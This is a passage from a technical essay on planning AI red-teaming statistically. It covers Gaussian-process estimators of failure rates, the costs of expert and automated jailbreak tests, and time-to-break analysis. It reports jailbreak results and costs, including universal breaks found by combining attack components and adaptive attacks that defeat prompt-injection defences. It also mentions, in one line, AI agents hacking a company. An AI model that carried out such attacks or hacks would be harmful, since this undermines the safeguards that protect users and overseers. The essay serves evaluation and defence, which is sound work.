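| B | fail | pass | pass | 33% | 85% |
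| C | pass | fail | fail | 67% | 15% |
| D | pass | pass | pass | 0% | 0% |

One failure shows that the new model resembles model 1, which changes the predictions for B and C. The prediction for D stays at 0% whatever we observe, even if the new model fails on D itself. Every earlier model passed D, so its features are all zero and the Gaussian process treats its score as certain. This is a serious limitation for red-teaming, where testers particularly want to find failures that no earlier model had.

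### An average score as an integral

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine benchmarks. Five of these cover mathematics, reasoning and law. The other four concern safety, but on these the models only labeled content as toxic or unsafe, and they failed when they disagreed with human raters. The study had no human attackers and used only one fidelity.

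ProEval estimates the average failure rate

$$S = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of each kind of prompt. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian quadrature. If $f$ is a Gaussian process, any weighted average of it has a normal distribution. For a benchmark of $M$ prompts, the mean and variance after $t$ tests are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mu_t(x_j), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[S] = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k_t(x_i,x_j).$$

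Here $\mu_t$ and $k_t$ are the Gaussian process's predicted mean and covariance after those tests. Errors shared by many prompts do not cancel in the sum, but independent errors at different prompts mostly do, so the estimate of the average can be good even if many individual predictions are poor.

When the features are based on earlier scores, the estimate before any test is the average of the earlier models' failure rates, and its variance is the variance of those rates. In the example, the earlier models failed on 50%, 25% and 25% of the prompts, so the estimate starts at 33% with a standard deviation of 14 points. If the earlier models all have similar failure rates and the new one resembles them, the estimate will be accurate without any testing.

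The selection rule picks the prompt that most reduces $\mathrm{Var}[S]$. This is the earlier variance-reduction rule with a single source and equal costs. In the example, testing prompt A reduces the standard deviation from 14 points to 7. Testing D would not change it, so the rule would never select D.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the learned prior gives an unbiased estimate with bounded error. The proof requires many more earlier models than tests of the new one. It therefore doesn't cover the experiments with a 1% budget, which used at most 15 earlier models and between 7 and 20 tests. The researchers point out that a developer could use its many training checkpoints as earlier models, which might come closer to meeting the condition.

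### Accurate estimates from scores, poor ones from text

The table shows the average error, in percentage points, over the nine benchmarks when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1% of each benchmark's prompts. For comparison, random sampling, which uses the failure rate on randomly chosen prompts as the estimate, had an average error of 6.7 points.

| Description of prompts | Gaussian process, prompts chosen at random | Gaussian process, prompts chosen by the rule | Benchmarks where the rule beat random sampling |
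|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 | 2 of 9 |
| Embeddings tuned on earlier models' scores | 5.6 | 7.3 | 4 of 9 |
| Earlier models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 | 9 of 9 |

Features based on earlier scores also beat, on every benchmark, four methods that use weights to correct uneven samples. Huang and colleagues report that on four of the benchmarks, ProEval came within one percentage point of the true rate with 8 to 65 times fewer tests than its competitors. But that count stops when the error first falls to one point, and a tester who doesn't know the true rate couldn't tell when that happens. After 13 to 20 tests, the error on three of those four benchmarks was between 1.3 and 1.6 points, so some of the estimates had probably come within a point and then moved further away.

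Raw embeddings gave worse estimates than random sampling, and on average the selection rule made them worse still. Results differed between models. For GPT-5, raw embeddings with the selection rule beat random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks. Luck probably explains part of this, because the rule always makes the same choices, so each of its figures comes from a single run. In another test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, raw embeddings had lower error on six of the nine benchmarks when they started from a 50% prediction for every prompt than when they used earlier scores, even though they had less information.

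Better embeddings may help a little. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, the error after 50 tests was 9.0 points with a 384-dimensional embedding and 4.3 points with the best 3,072-dimensional one. However, random sampling had an error of 6.2 points there after only 16 tests, which should fall to about 3.5 points after 50 because its error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests.

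Adding the model's own reasoning to the embedding reduced the error on six of seven benchmarks, though only trivially on one. This requires running the model on every prompt, so it saves on grading replies but not on generating them. In red-teaming, a similar approach could use the transcript of an automated test to help predict the result of an expert session.

### When earlier models are a poor guide

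The scores of earlier models can mislead if the new model behaves differently. Gemma 3 12B, a relatively small model, had a different pattern of mistakes from most others in the study. ProEval's estimate of Gemma's failure rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was off by 30 points, compared with 6 points for random sampling. A likely reason, as with prompt D, is that Gemma failed on many problems that nearly all the earlier models solved. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, another outlier, features based on earlier scores did worse than random sampling on four of seven benchmarks.

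Negative transfer is a loss of accuracy caused by borrowing from a source that behaves differently. Huang and colleagues measured it by building the prior from only two earlier models at a time. On GSM8K, the worst pairs produced up to 100 times the error of the best. Two models are an extreme case because they give the kernel a single dimension, so the new model's scores can differ from the average in only one pattern.

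To avoid bad matches, ProEval groups models that make similar mistakes on other benchmarks and uses only the earlier models in the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three earlier models, ProEval gives no estimate, which happened in 17 of 78 trials. In the other 61 trials, the average error was 2.74 points. Using all the earlier models in all 78 trials gave an average error of 2.77 points, so grouping barely reduced the average error, although it reduced the median error from 1.3 to 1.1 points.

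Newly released models may be especially hard to predict. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used old models to predict new ones on the benchmark collection HELM Lite, and found the new models harder to predict than randomly chosen ones with every selection method it tried. Ling and colleagues report that the advantage of past scores can shrink when performance improves a lot, and that random sampling can then remain competitive. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts whole benchmark scores, a few results from the new model help more than additional historical models. A developer with money left should therefore probably spend it on testing the new model rather than filling gaps in old models' records.

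### Treating passes and failures as Gaussian

ProEval fits a Gaussian process directly to zeros and ones instead of using the probit link described earlier. Huang and colleagues give two main reasons. Normal noise allows exact formulas for the distribution of $S$ and for fitting the prior, while a probit link does not. The probit link also requires approximations, whose errors could cancel the benefit of a more realistic model.

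They also tried a Gaussian process classifier. At a 1% budget, its error was 16.5 points on StrategyQA, compared with 6.2 for random sampling, and 5.2 points on SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems, compared with 6.5. They say more work is needed to determine how best to use classifiers for this purpose.

The shortcut seems reasonable for estimating an average, where errors at individual prompts partly cancel. It is riskier for mapping failure probabilities, where the assumption of constant noise matters more. Someone mapping rare and serious failures should probably use a probit model, despite the extra computation.

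### Embeddings are better at finding failures

Before ProEval, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a Gaussian process to search for language model failures. The Gaussian process uses sentence embeddings to predict a classifier's rating of how offensive each reply will be. The method, Bayesian red teaming, favours prompts that seem likely to produce an offensive reply and penalises those that resemble failures already found. On the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, with five collections of prompts and 20,000 queries for each, it found between 2 and 13 times as many failures as choosing prompts at random.

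Lee and colleagues also gave the Gaussian process an extra input that took little compute, the classifier's rating of the prompt itself. In four of the collections, the correlation between this rating and the rating of the reply was between 0.24 and 0.46. In the collection with the highest correlation, the extra input raised the share of queries that found a failure from 11% to 53%. Choosing the most offensive prompts reached 42% there, so the Gaussian process added much less than the rise from 11% to 53% suggests. In the other collections, the extra input raised the share by at most seven percentage points. They left combining human ratings with the classifier's to future work. That could have produced a two-source model, although the humans would have been judging replies and not attacking the chatbot.

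ProEval has three strategies for finding failures. The simplest searches an existing set of prompts for the highest value of

$$\alpha(x) = \big[\mu_t(x) + \beta\sigma_t(x) \ge \lambda\big]\; \sigma_t^2(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the score that counts as a failure, $\sigma_t(x)$ is the standard deviation of the prediction and the bracket is again 1 or 0. It first discards prompts that seem unlikely to fail, then picks the most uncertain of the rest. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much benefit of the doubt an uncertain prompt gets. The second strategy shows the highest-scoring prompts to a language model and asks it to write harder ones like them. This tends to produce variations on a theme, so the third strategy also picks a topic for each new prompt, balancing topics that have already produced failures against ones it has rarely tried.

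Each search had 100 tests. With raw embeddings and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, the share that found a failure was as follows.

| Strategy | Reasoning questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from existing prompts | 17% | 7% |
| ProEval's choice from existing prompts | 48% | 30% |
| New prompts without guidance | 30% | 7% |
| New prompts modelled on likely failures | 40% | 28% |
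| The same, with chosen topics | 26% | 31% |

For mathematics, the gain came from choosing good examples, because with random ones the generator found failures in only 6% of tests. Choosing topics made the failures more varied, but on the reasoning questions it found fewer of them than unguided generation. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, supplied the reference answers to the new questions. Huang and colleagues checked 80 of these answers by hand and found that 72 were right.

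Raw embeddings helped here even though they were poor at estimating averages. This may be partly because a search needs only a rough ranking of the prompts. If every prediction is ten points too high, the estimated average is also ten points too high, but the ranking is unchanged. Both methods also had far more results to learn from than most expert campaigns would provide, with 100 tests in each ProEval search and thousands in Bayesian red teaming.

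### Do failures vary smoothly?

A kernel is useful only if failures cluster among similar inputs. *ProbeLLM* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it searches for coherent regions of related failures. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped such regions for three models. They placed prompts on a 25-by-25 grid according to how indirect the request was and how much authority its writer claimed. An automated search sent 15,000 queries to each model, and two AI judges rated the harm in each reply from 0 to 1. For each cell, they kept the highest rating found.

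| Model | Cells filled | Average rating | Filled cells rated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 0.93 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 0.73 | 64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0.47 | 0% |

The maps for Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-Mini are nearly flat. A kernel would predict them well, but so would the average of a few tests. The map for GPT-OSS-20B is rough. Small changes to a prompt can switch the result between safe and harmful, so one test is little help in predicting the results of its immediate neighbours. But the harmful cells cluster in two broad areas, so a kernel might still learn the general pattern and treat the rest as noise.

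These maps are weak evidence about failure rates because each cell kept its highest rating instead of an average. Llama-3-8B received about 38 queries per filled cell on average. If 10% of attempts at a cell produced a harmful reply, 38 attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one. A flat map of worst results could therefore hide large differences in failure rates. The roughness could also be misleading, since a cell may look safe only because it received few queries.

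Munshi and colleagues also found abrupt changes at particular levels of authority. An ordinary kernel would blur these changes because it assumes the same smoothness everywhere. But some of them could come from the measurement. A language model placed the prompts on the grid by giving each a number between 0 and 1, and models often give multiples of 0.05. Those multiples never fall in the rows centred on 0.18, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.78. The narrow safer bands for Llama-3-8B lie close to three of these rows, at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Repeating the analysis on a coarser grid would show whether the bands are real.

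Testers can check smoothness on their own system before relying on a kernel. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a suitable design, which runs every prompt five times and then uses the results and the similarities between prompts to predict which prompts will fail under more extensive testing. If the similarities don't improve the predictions, a kernel based on them probably won't either.

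### Nobody has published the combined method

Three differently worded searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no two-source emulator applied to human red-teaming. The searches did not cover the wider web or news, and developers may have tried the idea without publishing it.

The closest method was *LABO* (2026), which uses Kennedy and O'Hagan's linear model to plan laboratory experiments. Its low-fidelity source is a language model's prediction of the result, and its high-fidelity source is the experiment. In a task about flow batteries, the predictions and results had a correlation of 0.81, so the predictions explained about 65% of the variance in the results. It's unclear whether automated tests predict expert red-teamers' results that well.

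Two other papers combine cheap and expensive judgments of AI systems, but neither uses a Gaussian process or human attackers. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) compares several options using a weak AI judge and determines when to switch to checking against reference answers. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), an AI judge rates every item and humans rate a sample, with more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly.

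The main thing missing is paired results from experts and automated tests on the same kinds of input and the same version of a model. Munshi and colleagues' maps could show how smoothly automated results vary, but not how smoothly the discrepancy between expert and automated results varies. Similarly, a developer may have automated results from dozens of earlier models but is unlikely to have expert sessions on the same inputs for more than a few of them.

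The two parts of the model could use different descriptions of the input. Thousands of automated tests might be enough to learn $f_L$ from embeddings or past scores, while the discrepancy could use the four-parameter grid kernel. The tester would join the two by averaging the automated predictions over the prompts in each cell. A developer that has already run both kinds of test on one version of a model could try this with little extra work, by hiding some of the expert results, predicting them with and without the automated results, and seeing whether the automated results improve the predictions.

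## What each kind of test costs

The information-per-cost rule divides by the cost of a test, so the tester needs to know that cost before running it. This is easy with simulators because the cost is machine time, which depends mostly on the fidelity setting, as it did on the choice of grid in Stroh and colleagues' fire study. Tests of AI systems differ from simulator runs in nearly every component of their cost.

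| Part of the cost | Simulation | Expert session | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the test | Machine time, known beforehand | Skilled labour, often until the first failure | Model use, up to a limit on turns or tokens |
| Scoring the result | Almost nothing | People reading transcripts | An AI judge, and people to check the judge |
| Before the first test | Building the simulator | Recruitment, vetting, secure access, support for testers | Building the attacker and the scoring |
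| Smallest purchase | One run | Often a day or more | One attempt |
| Wait for the result | The running time | Days or weeks | Minutes to hours |
| Later use | Stored output | Recorded attacks | The same tests on the next version |

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards partly by how long an expert takes to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The effort also depended on the type of request and the kind of access, so a tester can't look up a single value for $c_H$.

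As a rough guide to the price of skilled labour, from a different setting, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimated that people speeding up the training of a small language model spent very roughly \$2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. According to The Decoder, this came from about 16 hours of work at an assumed \$150 an hour, and most of the time went into ideas that didn't work.

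At \$150 an hour, the two breaks would have cost \$25 and just over \$1,000. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, which produced no working exploit, would have cost \$11,100. Red-teamers may charge quite different rates, but these figures differ because of the hours spent.

Working out what AI agents did also takes skilled people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, needed two staff members and an outside contractor.

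### The price of a break

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported the dollar cost of breaking AI models' safeguards. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known attack components on each of four leading models, along with 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. It counted universal breaks, meaning attacks that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five risk areas.

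| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal breaks from 1,000 random combinations | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Universal breaks from 500 expert-chosen combinations | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) |
| Average cost of a break by random search | \$58 | \$278 |

Neither set produced a universal break in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The dollar figures cover the use of the models but not the expert's time. At \$150 an hour, \$58 buys 23 minutes of that time. For a tester who needs a single break in Grok 4.5, the expert is the better choice if they can write one or two combinations in under 23 minutes. That seems quite possible, since 77% of the expert's combinations work. The case for the expert is stronger for a large collection, because the same 500 combinations were used on every model. At random-search prices, 385 breaks in Grok and 231 in Gemini would cost about \$87,000, which would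 pay for nearly 580 hours of expert time.

So the supposedly expensive source was probably cheaper per break. However, the red-teamer chose the combinations in advance and did not adapt them to the models' replies, so these figures show how much an expert can improve an automated test, not the price of an expert session as defined here.

Random search also saves a lot by giving up early. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost for an attacker who tries each combination on 8 requests and goes on to 103 only if at least half of the 8 succeed. If a share $s$ of combinations pass this screen, the average number of requests per combination is $8 + 95s$. With 10% passing, that is 17.5 requests instead of 103. In the risk areas where breaks turned up, screening cut the estimated cost by a factor of about 5 to 11, for example from \$6,200 to \$581 for Gemini in cybersecurity. (These estimates are for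 one risk area at a time and discount near-duplicates, so they are higher than the averages in the table.)

Where the search found nothing, the estimate is "more than \$14,200". If we test $N$ combinations and none works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in $N$ such combinations would work, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. A success therefore costs at least as much, on average, as testing $N/3$ combinations. This bound is the same for all 12 pairs of model and risk area where the search found no break, so we can't use it to tell whether Grok's biology safeguards are weaker than Claude's. An attacker with a better method than random search could pay far less.

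### When the cost is also the result

An expert who breaks a system in ten minutes costs little, and the ten minutes are also the main finding. If the money runs out before the expert succeeds, the tester learns only that a break takes longer than the time paid for. Let $T$ be the time to the first failure and $h$ the time limit. The tester observes

$$\tilde T = \min(T, h), \qquad \Delta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \le h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

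Statisticians call a result with $\Delta = 0$ right-censored, and the methods for such data time-to-event analysis.

Suppose five sessions have a limit of eight hours. Three find a failure, after 1, 3 and 6 hours, and two reach the limit. Averaging the three successful sessions gives 3.3 hours, which ignores the hardest cases. Counting the other two as failures at eight hours gives 5.2, which is still too low because they would have taken longer. A better estimate uses the probability of everything observed. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, each session contributes

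$$\lambda^{\Delta} e^{-\lambda \tilde T}$$

to the likelihood. The most likely rate is the number of failures divided by the total hours, here 3/26, which means an average wait of 8.7 hours.

This also lets us compare sessions of different lengths. The probability that a session of $h$ hours finds a failure is $1 - e^{-\lambda h}$. In the example, this is 60% for eight hours and 21% for two. Sessions that find no failures also help us estimate the rate. Trajectory Labs found no working exploit in 74 hours spread over four tasks. If we treat those hours as one search at a constant rate, the average time to find an exploit is at least 25 hours, with 95% confidence.

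Automated attacks that adapt produce the same kind of data. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* describes iterative attacks that stop when they succeed or reach a limit on queries, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a success measure that discounts for the steps used. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that tighter limits on turns and retries reduce some attacks' success much more than others'. In the two-source model, the logarithms of the two rates could replace the hidden quantities behind the probit link:

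$$\log \lambda_H(x) = \rho \log \lambda_L(x) + \delta(x).$$

Here $\lambda_L$ is the failure rate per automated turn, and $\lambda_H$ is the failure rate per expert hour. The sources can then have different limits, and even different units of time.

A constant rate is a simplification. Experts probably try familiar attacks first, so the rate may fall once those attacks fail and rise again as they learn how the system behaves. A few dozen sessions are too few to estimate much of that pattern.

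The more serious assumption is that the time limit does not depend on how close the expert was to succeeding. A contract for a fixed number of hours satisfies this assumption. If experts quit when an attack looks hopeless, or managers extend only the promising sessions, the unfinished sessions will be harder than average, and treating them as typical would make the system look weaker than it is.

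### Deciding which attempts to continue

Testers with a limited budget must decide which attempts get more turns. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) sets a limit in advance on how many replies to sample from a language model for each prompt. Its simplest version draws each limit at random, regardless of the prompt. Prompts that rarely produce an unsafe reply are then seldom sampled enough times, and the few that are need enormous weights to represent the rest. The main version therefore sets the limit according to the prompt.

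DAPRO, the method in Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), allocates turns adaptively across multi-turn attacks. Its successor, PROBE, handles tasks that arrive one by one. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) aims to predict, before an agent starts a task, a number of interactions that will be enough for it to succeed in, say, 90% of cases.

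Checking such a bound requires running tasks up to it, which the budget doesn't always allow. PROBE therefore chooses tasks at random, continuing each one to the bound with probability $\pi$ and otherwise stopping it where the user left it. If the agent still hasn't succeeded at the bound, that miss counts $1/\pi$ times, to account for misses among the stopped tasks. With $\pi = 1/4$, each observed miss counts as four. The resulting estimate is right on average but noisy, so PROBE fills in a model's guess for the stopped tasks and makes an opposite correction to the completed ones, so that errors in the guess cancel on average.

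PROBE also sets $\pi$ for each task to bring the share of correct bounds closer to the target, while keeping expected spending within the budget at every point. In experiments on software engineering and on answering questions from retrieved documents, uncorrected bounds were too low too often, while a method with weights but without the other improvements gave bounds that were higher than necessary. PROBE's bounds were tighter, and the share that were correct was closer to the target.

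Those experiments measured how long agents took to succeed at ordinary tasks. Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest using the same framework for unsafe behaviour, but it assumes a reliable way to detect that behaviour. A manager could also use the lottery to decide which expert sessions to extend. The manager could give promising sessions a higher chance of extension and still correct for it, provided that the chance depends only on recorded information and the manager records it too.

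### Fixed costs, whole days and late results

Before an expert session on weapons or cyberattacks, the developer has to find people with the right knowledge, vet them, perhaps wait for security clearance, and set up secure access. Security can become a permanent expense. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, the organisation has since hired a security lead and is adding more security staff.

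Automated tests also have fixed costs. To check their automated scoring, Timm and colleagues had five experts label 600 replies, labelled a fifth of them again, and re-examined 84 disagreements. At an assumed five minutes each, these 804 judgments would take 67 hours and cost about \$10,000 at \$150 an hour. The random searches on Grok and Gemini together cost about \$8,700, if the prices in the table are simple averages.

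Spending days producing and reading violent or abusive material may also harm testers. Counselling, breaks and shorter days add to the price of a session, and $c_H$ can include them. The remaining harm is better handled by limiting each person's hours, because a rule that treated exposure as just another expense would keep assigning the worst material to whoever gets results fastest.

Developers usually hire experts by the day or the week. At \$150 an hour, an eight-hour day costs \$1,200. If the system breaks after ten minutes and the expert has nothing else to test, that one result costs \$1,200, so it makes sense to keep a list of further inputs. Extra sessions that day cost nothing more, so the tester should rank these inputs by information per hour. Before booking the day, the developer should compare the best full day of sessions with the automated tests the same money would buy.

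Expert results also arrive late, because someone has to review the transcripts. With graded scores, normally distributed noise and fixed parameters, the tester can reduce the model's variances as soon as a session is booked, because their formula doesn't use the results. The tester can then use the reduced variances to choose automated tests while waiting. This doesn't work for times to failure, because the information gained depends on what happens in the session. A result that arrives after the release decision can't inform it, so it should score zero for that purpose.

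### When automated tests stop being cheap

A single prompt and reply cost very little, but agents can work on one task for hours. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes a study in which agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models used in code chat, mostly for reading. The Decoder reports that METR allowed agents up to \$10,000 per run in a comparison with people. At \$150 an hour, that would pay for about 67 hours of human work. Those agents were doing research, not red-teaming, but testing how an agent behaves over a long project could cost a similar amount.

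Prices may keep rising as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that the number of tokens AI systems generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. He thinks the cost of the best performance may plausibly be growing exponentially, despite large gains in efficiency.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues note that attack methods differ in computing cost by orders of magnitude, so the price of an automated test also varies. The price of scoring varies too. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, study how to divide a budget among AI judges with different prices and reliabilities.

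The formula given earlier for estimating an average failure rate can be used to find the price above which automated tests are no longer worth adding. If their results have a correlation of 0.9 with those of expert sessions, automated tests that cost a tenth as much as a session cut the error to 52% of what expert sessions alone would give, but they stop helping once they cost more than 39% as much. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 7%.

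Better software can bring the price down again. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a model used for cybersecurity tasks. The best version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed. If one engineer did this work for \$12,000 and every later run became 87% cheaper, the savings would cover the cost after about 280 runs that originally cost \$50 each, or nearly 14,000 runs that originally cost \$1 each.

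### Recorded attacks as future tests

If the developer records an expert's successful attack, it can run the attack again for the price of an automated test. Repeating the attack on the same system shows how reliable it is, since a single success could come from an attack that works 5% of the time or 95%. FAR.AI's cost estimate includes a sample of 103 requests for this purpose, which is enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with an 80% chance of recognising the better attack and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the other.

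Testers can reuse recorded attacks to compare later systems without running new sessions. AISI compared models using attacks selected from a public competition, and Timm and colleagues recommend turning the attacks that red-teamers discover into reusable templates. They expect exact copies of public attacks to become less effective as developers patch the widely circulated ones, so they mostly adapted the underlying ideas instead of copying prompts. Recorded conversations are also harder to reuse because the expert wrote each message in response to a particular reply, and a new model may reply differently.

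If a replay fails, the old attack no longer works, but an expert might still find a new one. The tester should therefore treat replays as a separate cheap source with its own discrepancy, as in the graph model described earlier, not as extra expert sessions.

Replays still add to the value of an expert session. In the one-input example, a session after 12 automated batches reduced the variance by 0.101 and cost 100 units. Suppose replaying its recorded attacks would also reduce the variance by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 on the next three versions of the system. If we count those reductions equally and ignore the small cost of running the replays, the total reduction is 0.136. This raises the session's score as much as cutting its price from 100 units to 74 would.

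### A cost function for the rule

The price of a test now depends on the input and on how long the tester lets it run. For an expert session with a limit of $h$ hours, it is roughly

$$c_H(x,h) = a + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(T,h)\big] + r = a + w\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda_H(x)h}}{\lambda_H(x)} + r,$$

where $a$ is the cost of preparing the session, $w$ the hourly rate and $r$ the cost of reviewing the transcript. (This assumes that the expert stops at the first failure and can use the remaining time on something else.) An automated attack has a similar formula, with turns in place of hours and an AI judge in place of the reviewer. The same rate $\lambda_H(x)$ predicts both the result and the bill, so the tester doesn't need a separate model of running times like the one used for some simulations.

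The rule then becomes

$$\max_{x,\,s,\,h}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_n\big[U_n - U_{n+1} \mid x,s,h\big] + R_s(x)}{\mathbb{E}_n\big[c_s(x,h)\big]}.$$

Here $R_s(x)$ is the value of later replays, and $h$ is the limit on hours or turns. A result that arrives too late for the decision adds nothing to the first term.

The rule divides the average information per session by the average time per session. Averaging the hourly rates of individual sessions instead can overstate how much information a tester gets. Suppose every session gives one unit of information, but half end after ten minutes and half run for eight hours. The average of the hourly rates is 3.1 units, because each short session has a rate of six units per hour. Over many sessions, the tester would actually get 0.24 units per hour, which is the average information divided by the average time.

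Under a constant failure rate, a session provides $1-e^{-\lambda h}$ units of Fisher information (the reciprocal of the squared standard error) about $\log\lambda$. It takes $(1-e^{-\lambda h})/\lambda$ hours on average, so the information per hour is $\lambda$. An input that breaks after ten minutes on average gives 42 times as much information per hour as one that takes seven hours. The rule would favour weak inputs until their failure rates were well known. That is suitable for mapping relative weakness, but a developer who wants to know whether its strongest safeguards are strong enough has to pay for slow sessions, and should choose $U_n$ accordingly.

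Preparation time makes longer session limits more attractive. If each session needs an hour of preparation, paid at the same rate, and the average time to failure is seven hours, a two-hour limit gives 0.091 units of information per paid hour and an eight-hour limit gives 0.118. Having no limit gives 0.125, so an eight-hour limit achieves most of the possible gain.

The score can't properly account for fixed costs. Suppose recruiting experts costs 1,000 units and each session costs 100. If the tester charges the whole 1,000 to the first session, they will probably never book one, but if they ignore it, they may recruit experts for a single session. The tester should instead compare two complete plans, one that spends the whole budget on automated tests and one that pays for recruitment first and divides the rest between both sources.

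## What each kind of test measures

An automated test usually estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, while an expert red-teaming session shows whether a persistent person succeeded at all. The two may therefore measure different things, whereas engineers can usually assume that a coarse simulator and a fine one approximate the same physical quantity.

### From attempts to sessions

Suppose a session consists of $k$ independent attempts, each with the same chance $p$ of success. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the session finds a failure with probability

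$$P = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 100 attempts, small differences in $p$ become large differences in $P$:

| Success per attempt, $p$ | Success per session, $P$ | $\log(-\log(1-p))$ | $\log(-\log(1-P))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | −6.91 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 63% | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 99% | −2.97 | 1.63 |

No straight line fits the raw rates. Between the first two rows, $p$ rises by 0.9 percentage points and $P$ by 54. Between the last two, $p$ rises by four points and $P$ by only 36. But the last two columns always differ by 4.6, which is $\log 100$. To see why, rewrite the formula as $1-P = (1-p)^k$ and take logarithms twice:

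$$\log(-\log(1-P)) = \log k + \log(-\log(1-p)).$$

Statisticians call this scale the complementary log-log. If the two-source model uses it instead of the probit scale, repetition alone gives a slope of $\rho = 1$ and a constant discrepancy of $\log k$. The model of times to failure described earlier has the same property, with hours or turns in place of attempts. On the probit scale, the gap between the two rates would instead grow from 1.8 in the top row to 4.2 in the bottom row.

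If the slope estimated from the paired pilot is far from 1, the sources differ in more than the number of attempts. A pilot of 30 pairs could detect only a large departure from 1.

Success rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured per attempt or per challenge. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public platform where users try to get past the protections of language models. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. They averaged about 32 attempts per challenge, for which the formula predicts a 47% solve rate when $p$ is 1.97%.

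The close match is partly luck. The success rate per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, which received about a quarter of all attempts. Without the hardest challenge, the overall success rate per attempt would have been about 2.6%.

The conversion works for a single prompt but can be badly wrong for an average over prompts. Suppose prompts succeed in 20% of single attempts against each of two systems. In the first system, every prompt has a 20% chance of success, so after 49 attempts per prompt nearly all of them have succeeded at least once. In the second, a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, so after 49 attempts per prompt only 20% of them have succeeded.

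Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in two Llama 2 chat models. They varied the settings that control how randomly the models choose words, and the average success rate of single attempts stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But more random settings raised the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, because many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A tester should therefore run each prompt several times, convert its single-attempt success rate into a chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, and then average those chances across prompts.

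### Attackers who learn

Experts adapt to each reply, so their attempts are not independent and the chance of success varies during the session. If $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed, then

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

If the chance of success is 1% per attempt for the first 50 attempts and 2% for the next 50, the session succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 63% if the chance stays at 1%. Hidden differences between requests lower the success rate. Suppose half the requests that a tester has grouped together can never succeed, and the other half succeed in 2% of attempts. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on one request picked at random from the group have only a 43% chance of at least one success.

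Experts' learning causes little error in the two-source model if it multiplies the chance of success by roughly the same factor on every input, because for small probabilities this adds another constant on the log-log scale. But experts probably learn more on some inputs than on others, perhaps because some refusals reveal more about the safeguard. This variation is part of the discrepancy, and only expert sessions can measure it.

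A fixed list of attacks can miss what an adaptive attacker would find, however often the tester runs it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. In the designers' own tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences meant to stop a model from obeying malicious instructions in material it reads, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adaptive automated search more than 95%. In a contest with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

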